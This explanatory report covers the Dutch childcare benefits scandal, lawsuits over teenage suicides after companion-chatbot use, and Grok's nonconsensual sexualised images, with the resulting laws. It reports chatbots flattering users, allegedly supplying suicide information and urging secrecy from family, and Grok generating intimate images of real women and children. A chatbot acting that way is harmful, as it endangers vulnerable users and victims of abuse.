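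The ombudsman's report covered most of the CAF 11 story, but the ministry treated the affair as a single, closed case. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, while Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws looked for documents. In June 2019, after questions from both news organisations, Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learned that the office had had no good reason to treat the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. Similar cases emerged that summer. In October the Council of State abandoned the "all or nothing" rule, and in November an official advisory committee found "institutional bias". When parents finally received their files that winter, many pages were completely blacked out. Snel resigned on 18 December.

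Leijten still thought the official inquiries had been too narrow and designed to limit the state's liability, according to DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020). In November 2020 she and seven other members of parliament questioned ministers and senior officials in public under oath. In their report, published on 17 December, they blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won the election, and he remained prime minister.

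The change in 2019 probably came from evidence that the parents were innocent and that officials had withheld information. Before then, the government could present the parents as suspected fraudsters, who got little sympathy after the Bulgarian affair. A single family's file could look like bad luck or poor bookkeeping, but hundreds of similar files from one agency showed a pattern. The secrecy also kept the story in the news. Photographs of the blacked-out pages were easy to understand, and Palmen's memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, after repeated requests from parliament.

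### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every victim. It had expected a few thousand victims, but about 44,000 people received compensation. Those who lost more can claim more, but this second stage has been slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims settles about 300 a month, but needs to settle at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. State secretary Sandra Palmen, whose advice the benefits office ignored in 2017, is now trying to speed it up.

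The government has also postponed a promised review of every case in which victims' children went into care, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children because officials should have foreseen what eight years of repayment demands would do to the family. The court called the case exceptional and said its ruling did not cover all victims' children (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*).

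Many of the people who received money may not have been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, which spoke to seven people closely involved and read internal emails. The government had compensated parents whose benefit had apparently been stopped without a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that the benefits office had sent many of these letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that its records of them were accurate. But ministers had not let staff use those records. According to *NRC*'s sources, the ministers feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

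The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. The government doesn't plan to reclaim the money. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the mistake delayed help for real victims. Believing parents without checking their claims was an understandable reaction to years of disbelieving them, but it meant that those who had lost the most waited longer.

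### Fines, a register and a supervisor

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of some 270,000 people suspected of fraud, many of whom did not know they were on it. Since one part of the state was paying another, the fines mattered mainly as official findings of wrongdoing.

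In December 2022 the government opened a public register where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies describe the algorithms they use, including their purpose and the data they rely on. Registration was largely voluntary. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority became the national coordinating supervisor for algorithms. Its new department collects warnings, publishes regular reports on risks and works with other regulators, but public bodies don't generally need its approval before they use an algorithm.

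Recent assessments are mostly negative. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article for local officials, reports that register entries are incomplete, that the government's guidance on algorithms is often unknown or too complex, and that algorithms bought from companies are a blind spot. In November 2026 the Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority, which no longer runs the benefits office, fell short on ten of the twelve points checked. Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) lists security, algorithms and discrimination among the problems. Supervision is detecting failings, but the regulator's budget will fall by €3.1 million to €56.8 million in 2027, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026).

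Another discriminatory system stayed in use after the scandal. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple algorithm to choose which students to check for fraud, and it disproportionately selected those with a migration background. DUO started using it in 2012, long before the register existed, and stopped only in 2023, after journalists exposed the problem. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticises the lack of proactive oversight.

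Checking for such bias is also legally difficult, because it can require data on people's origins that privacy law normally protects. In September 2026 the regulator told the finance ministry that the tax authority could use sensitive data for these checks in exceptional cases (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

### Was it an algorithm scandal?

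Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames the design of the risk model for the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents. But its Q&A on the same research, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention.

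The second description fits the evidence better. The benefits office was already cancelling whole years of benefit before the 2013 crackdown, and the CAF team chose its targets by agency. The model helped determine which families suffered, but the harm was so severe because of the "all or nothing" rule and the officials and judges who applied it. Under milder rules, a parent with a high score would have had to send in some paperwork and perhaps repay a small sum. Without the model, the same rules would still have ruined families, though not all the same ones. There seems to be no count of the victims the model selected.

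Its unequal treatment of foreigners was a wrong in itself, even though officials searching by hand did the same. (Psychologists have found that discrimination by an algorithm angers people less than discrimination by a person.)

Some critics say that talk of algorithms drew attention away from the law and the administration. This is a fair criticism of much foreign commentary, but not of Dutch politicians. The 2020 inquiry dealt with the model only briefly, and risk profiles that used nationality were outside its remit. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives, examined how the scandal could have happened and also blamed members of parliament and the press for creating hype about fraud. The main legal fixes came well before the register. The government ended "all or nothing" repayments in December 2019, and parliament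 added a hardship clause in 2020.

The Netherlands has still not made a larger change to the law. Asscher had wanted the state to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would not receive advances they might later have to repay. The government dropped the plan in 2018, and later cabinets revived it but kept postponing it.

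## Teenage suicides and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a chatbot people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that. Character.AI, a Californian start-up, lets users talk to invented characters, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that some users also confide in. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the systems learn to flatter, a tendency called sycophancy. Roughly half of American teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11% use them daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a briefing for Californian legislators.

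Since October 2024, several American families have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. Companies have since restricted what teenagers can do with chatbots, California has passed two laws, and New York has passed a stricter one. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of young people who die by suicide.

### The families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI bot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product to children, that the bot had drawn her son into sexualised conversations, and that the product did not respond properly when he wrote about suicide. *SB 243* (Bennett, 2025), an analysis for the California Assembly,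 quotes some of the messages. The bot objected when he first mentioned suicide, but it stayed in character, and its last replies did not address the danger he was in.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

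Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually told it more about himself, including that he intended to kill himself. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued.

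OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply that November, it argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had broken its terms of use. But in August the company had acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions".

These deaths became public issues mainly through the lawsuits. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Sewell Setzer, also after using Character.AI. Her family did not sue until September 2025, when the other two cases were already well known. The complaints quoted the chat logs at length, so reporters and legislators could read what the chatbots had written instead of relying on a parent's account.

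### How California's first law lost its audits

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 243 in early 2025, and Garcia travelled to California twice that year to support it. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 5. By July the bill contained fairly strong rules, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) sets out. Companies would have had to undergo regular outside audits and take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave.

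TechNet, a trade group, led the opposition. It complained that the definition of a companion chatbot was so broad that it included general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The day after the Raines filed their lawsuit, Padilla answered this objection in a letter to his colleagues about Adam, which his office published (California Senate District 18, 2025). He argued that the bill had to keep covering general-purpose chatbots because Adam had used one.

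The final definition of a companion chatbot includes any system that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots, work tools, some video game characters and smart speakers. But amendments on 4 September weakened much of the rest of the bill. The table compares the July bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October.

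| Provision | Bill in July 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of every conversation | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and for all known minors |
| Reminder every three hours | For all users | For known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Protocol for suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services | Required | Required |
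| Limits on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use | Required | Removed |
| Independent audits | Required, with a public summary | Removed |
| Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and what its protocols are, from July 2027 |
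| Right to sue for people injured by a violation | Yes | Yes |

In his letter of 27 August, Padilla had still listed preventing "addictive engagement patterns" first among the bill's protections. After the amendments, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the bill "little more than value signaling". It objected in particular that companies had to protect only users they knew were children, which gave them a reason not to find out users' ages.

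The change to the annual report attracted less attention. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) had warned in July that the original version might be unconstitutional, because a federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated controversial posts. That may be why legislators changed it, though Bennett's analysis gives no reason. The new version counts how often a safeguard operated, but not how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is closer to what the families complained about.

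The right to sue remained despite TechNet's objection that it would expose companies to claims over trivial faults, such as a reminder that failed to appear. The judiciary committee answered that a claimant must have suffered a real injury, so a missing reminder alone would not be enough.

### Company changes and the bills in Congress

Companies acted before Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta also introduced parental controls for its chatbots. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably influenced these companies more than the law did, since it required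 neither parental alerts nor a ban on under-18s.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested for and limited harm to children. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, the maker of Grok. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

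Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a Senate subcommittee five days later. In late October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and make it a crime to offer children chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct.

Rival bills soon followed the GUARD Act. In June 2026 two senators proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal child safety and privacy rules for chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House passed a package of online safety bills on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that differences with the Senate left its future unclear.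 Another pair of senators introduced a companion chatbot bill in July. In August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. In late October the GUARD Act had not become law, and Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

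### Adam's Law and the New York ban

On the day he signed Senate Bill 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct. He feared it could amount to a total ban for minors, and promised to work on another bill the next year. In early 2026 the vetoed bill's sponsor, the children's media group Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure instead. Other child safety groups objected to the proposal's contents and to the use of a ballot measure, and the two organizations dropped it.

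Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and a third legislator, Buffy Wicks, then wrote a new bill based partly on that measure. Bauer-Kahan said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that what happened to Adam Raine was "not an edge case; it is a warning". In April the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI supported the final version. The Senate approved it 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law.

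GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Most of the new duties start in July 2027:

- Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing one, and reduce the risks they find.
- By default, a child can use a company's chatbots for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.
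- If a company concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks.
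- Outside audits return, every two years from 2029. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies must alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm, but the law's text lets them offer the crisis line instead. This was one of several late concessions. The 1 July version of the bill required notification to linked parents within 12 hours, annual audits, and a way for researchers to study the audit data, but the final text included none of these.

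Adam's Law also repeals the parts of Senate Bill 243 that cover users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the repeal. As written, then, neither the old reminders nor the new limits will apply in the first half of 2027.

New York already had a law on companion chatbots, but California's 2025 law was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law. From 1 January 2027 it bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for under-18s, including pretending to be human, using flattery and encouraging secrecy. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children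 from AI chatbots* (2026), and can ask a court to shut a chatbot down. Earlier that month, eight states had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have pressed for wording in these bills that would exempt some of their main products.

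### How large is the risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people. OpenAI put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, or about 560,000 people.

These numbers are large, but they do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in any given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. OpenAI also produced the estimates with its own software, which can miss indirect statements and misclassify others. Even so, if ChatGPT responded badly to only one in a hundred of the users in these estimates, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

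Researchers have found both benefits and harms. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. But the study had no comparison group, and students it had harmed may have stopped using the app before the survey. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

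The evidence on sycophancy comes from better-controlled experiments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. The experiment supports the families' claim that a chatbot can reinforce what a person already thinks, although it did not concern suicide.

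McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 100 times each. The chatbots mostly handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would recommend, but were inconsistent on those in between. Adam Raine's conversations lasted for months, but the researchers asked each question on its own, so they could not have found the weakness OpenAI has described in long conversations.

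#### Why the cases cannot settle it

If half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, about half of the teenagers who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. Parents faced a similar problem with vaccines, because some children fell ill by chance soon after an injection. Chat logs are better evidence than timing alone because they record what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger, and they may persuade a jury that it contributed to a particular death. But they cannot show how many people chatbots have helped through a crisis, because a prevented death does not lead to a lawsuit.

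National statistics don't help much either. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then fell somewhat. So many things affect the rate that a moderate effect of chatbots, in either direction, could easily go unnoticed. A convincing study would follow many young people and link their conversations to what later happened to them. Only the companies have those conversations, and the data that Senate Bill 243 requires them to report will not be enough for such a study.

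### Do the rules fit the failures?

Telling users that a chatbot is not human would probably not have helped in either of the best-known cases. Sewell Setzer knew that he was talking to software, according to *The New York Times*, and Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up. The Raines do not claim that Adam mistook ChatGPT for a person. The legislature's 2026 briefing quotes research suggesting that people remain attached to a chatbot even when they know it is not human.

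The three-hour reminder is even weaker. Bennett's analysis cites a statistics website's estimate that Character.AI users spend about two hours a day on it. If that is right, an average user would never see the reminder, even if they spent the whole two hours in one conversation.

Requiring a crisis protocol addresses Garcia's complaint that Character.AI had no proper response when her son wrote about suicide. It addresses the Raine case less well because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT referred Adam to help many times. The alleged failure was in what ChatGPT wrote between those referrals. Senate Bill 243 also requires a protocol to prevent harmful content, but without audits, nobody outside the company can easily check whether it works. The annual count of referrals could mislead, because a year of conversations like Adam's would add more than 100 to the total and make the safeguard appear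 to be working.

Garcia's other main complaint was that Character.AI had designed its product to make children dependent on it. Legislators removed the part of the July 2025 bill that came closest to addressing this complaint, the rule on rewards and engagement. Adam's Law restores part of that rule by turning off notifications and barring chatbots from discouraging breaks.

Adam's Law fits the Raines' allegations much better. Its limits on memory and session length directly address the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI admitted, and its alerts to parents address secrecy. But the two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager can move to another chatbot. A company that offers the crisis line need not warn parents of the danger. It must notify them, where practicable, only once it knows the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Parents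 who have not linked an account may not hear of the danger in time either. The law's special protections also stop at 18. The legislature's briefing lists the death of a 23-year-old in Texas in July 2025 after a long conversation with ChatGPT, and only the general crisis protocol would have applied to him.

### Objections

A law that treats children differently requires companies to find out who is a child, which can mean collecting data about everybody. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy institute, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification one of several ineffective ideas borrowed from social media law and warns against moral panic. The objection to age checks applies most strongly to the GUARD Act, which would require adults to prove their age to use a chatbot.

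The state laws are milder. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company in California can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that determines age relies first on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, so it doesn't need to see a passport. New York requires companies to offer at least one method of checking age that doesn't use government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). This approach protects privacy but is less accurate, because whoever sets up a device can enter a false age.

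The rules may also take support away from teenagers who have little of it. Some value a chatbot because it is always available and does not judge them, and the relief that students reported in the Replika survey was real. A ban like Character.AI's or the GUARD Act's would remove this support for everyone under 18. Adam's Law allows children two hours a day and lets chatbots give them information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but chatbots may not encourage children to rely on them for emotional support. These limits probably help teenagers who turn to a friend or a counsellor instead, but may not help those who turn to nobody.

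Alerts to parents raise the same difficulty. They might have saved Adam Raine, whose parents did not know how much danger he was in. They could also endanger a child whose parents are the problem, which is why Adam's Law makes an exception when a notification would risk serious harm. The law also requires companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told. That is fair to them, but some will stop confiding in the chatbot as a result. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, makes a broader complaint about another federal bill, arguing that families should be able to set their own rules. (Some critics also fear that child safety laws crowd out action on the dangers of frontier models.)

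Free speech is the objection most likely to succeed in court. By July 2025 judges had blocked two earlier California laws on children's use of the internet while lawsuits continued. A rule against flattery or claiming to have feelings restricts what a chatbot may write, and courts usually examine such rules more strictly than a requirement to assess risks. Vague wording also makes such laws harder to defend. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

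Defenders of these laws reply that a chatbot is a product, and that a state can require a safe design for a product sold to children even if its output is words. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case gave this argument some support, but it was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

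## Sexualised images made by Grok and the laws against them

"Nudification" apps use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. An early one, DeepNude, appeared in 2019, and by 2025 dozens of websites sold the service. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot, Grok. Grok has its own account on Musk's social network, X, so users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or without clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the people in the photos were children.

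The following July, the EU passed a law against AI systems that make such images, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The same law postponed the EU's main requirements for high-risk AI.

### Counting the images

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). It classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised with AI's help (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok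 flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

The CCDH's total is higher partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children. The CCDH also defined sexualised images broadly. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that underwear or swimwear was enough for an image to count. The researchers did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, so they could not tell how many people had consented.

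The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make the estimate wrong by a fifth in either direction. Judging age from a picture adds further error. But even if the true figure were much lower, Grok would still have made thousands of these images in less than two weeks.

### X's changing response

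X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). At first, Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

Around 9 January, X limited image editing to paying subscribers, and critics said it was now charging for the abuse. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. The separate Grok app reportedly still did so, and AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, found ways around the restrictions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images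 were still on the platform.

xAI had few people working on the problem. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### The investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Both had restored access by 1 February, after X promised stronger safeguards.

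Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation into the company on 12 January. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns what people encounter on a platform. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the investigation does not include xAI because the Act gives Ofcom little power over images that a standalone chatbot creates. In February the British data protection regulator began investigating both X and xAI.

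Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts that had not proved their age could still access some pornography on X. This fault had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, but had not yet reached a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

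California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing the images. In February he said the investigation was continuing and that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done.

The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of annual revenue. The case was still unresolved in early December. Vergnolle points out that the three annual risk reports X has published under this law never mention Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

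In July the Labour MP Jess Asato, one of the victims, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

X restricted the feature within about three weeks of its release, long before regulators in London or Brussels could have fined it. The blocks, the bad publicity and the threat of penalties all came at once, so it is hard to say which had the most effect.

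### Laws and campaigns before the scandal

The British government could act quickly because Parliament had already made it a crime, in June 2025, to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Victims and a Conservative peer, Charlotte Owen, had campaigned for the offence, but ministers had not brought it into force. On 12 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to do so, and it took effect on 6 February. The government had also announced a ban on nudification tools on 18 December 2025, days before Grok's new feature appeared. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

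The United States had the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The law grew out of cases in schools. In 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and several of her friends. Her mother struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and the family took the problem to their senator, Ted Cruz. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the bill, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

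The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that people could misuse this rule to get lawful posts taken down.

The Act was of limited use in January 2026. The 48-hour rule did not take effect until 19 May. The criminal offence covers images of nudity and sexual acts but not of people in bikinis, and it was written with people who post images in mind, whereas on X the chatbot posted them. The Act also doesn't ban the tools used to make the images. On 13 January, the Senate responded to the scandal by passing a bill to let victims sue, which it had previously passed in 2024.

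A 2024 EU directive on violence against women has a similar gap. It gives governments until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but it targets the person who shares them, not the company that supplies the software.

### How the ban joined the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it did so because governments were late in appointing regulators and the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. The proposal did not mention nudification.

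The scandal began about five weeks later. Parliament's political groups disagreed at first about whether the AI Act needed an explicit ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, they changed their minds because a coalition of 57 members of Parliament pressed for a ban, and France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole omnibus without one. Another reason was that the Commission admitted, in a letter to a member of Parliament, that EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

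Governments added the ban to their position on 10 March, at the last minute, and the main groups in Parliament agreed on it the next day. Negotiators settled the final text on 7 May, after a nine-hour meeting. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The text came into force on 27 July.

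This is good evidence that the scandal caused the ban, or at least caused it to arrive in 2026. The Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline to review the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and might eventually have proposed a similar ban. But the omnibus was already going through Parliament, so the ban's supporters could use the policy window by adding the ban to that bill.

### What the ban covers

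European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the law by offering a system in either of two cases:

- It intends the system to make such material.
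- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

Users break it only if they set out to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The second case matters most for Grok because xAI sells it as a general assistant. A ban limited to apps advertised for undressing people would not have covered it. The law also lets companies choose their safeguards, such as filtering requests or checking finished images, as long as the safeguards work.

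According to the law's preamble, however, the ban does not affect realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are covered. It therefore does not cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, the request most associated with the scandal. Such pictures may still break privacy or data protection law. The British offence is somewhat wider, because it can cover pictures of a person in underwear.

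X has left Grok out of its risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which could also hinder enforcement. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission is supposed to start from the platform's own assessment. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but it may have to begin without an assessment that covers Grok.

The specialised websites have so far mostly kept operating. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026), working with Benjamin Shultz, found that nine of the ten most visited were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. EU users had made 6.3 million visits to these sites in October. The two journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mainly relied on users to tick a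 box confirming that the person had consented. Because the picture didn't show a real person, the test could not establish that the sites were breaking the law. Regulators will have the same problem unless volunteers let them use real photographs.

The Commission began with the companies that lead people to these services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. Draft guidelines on how to apply the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

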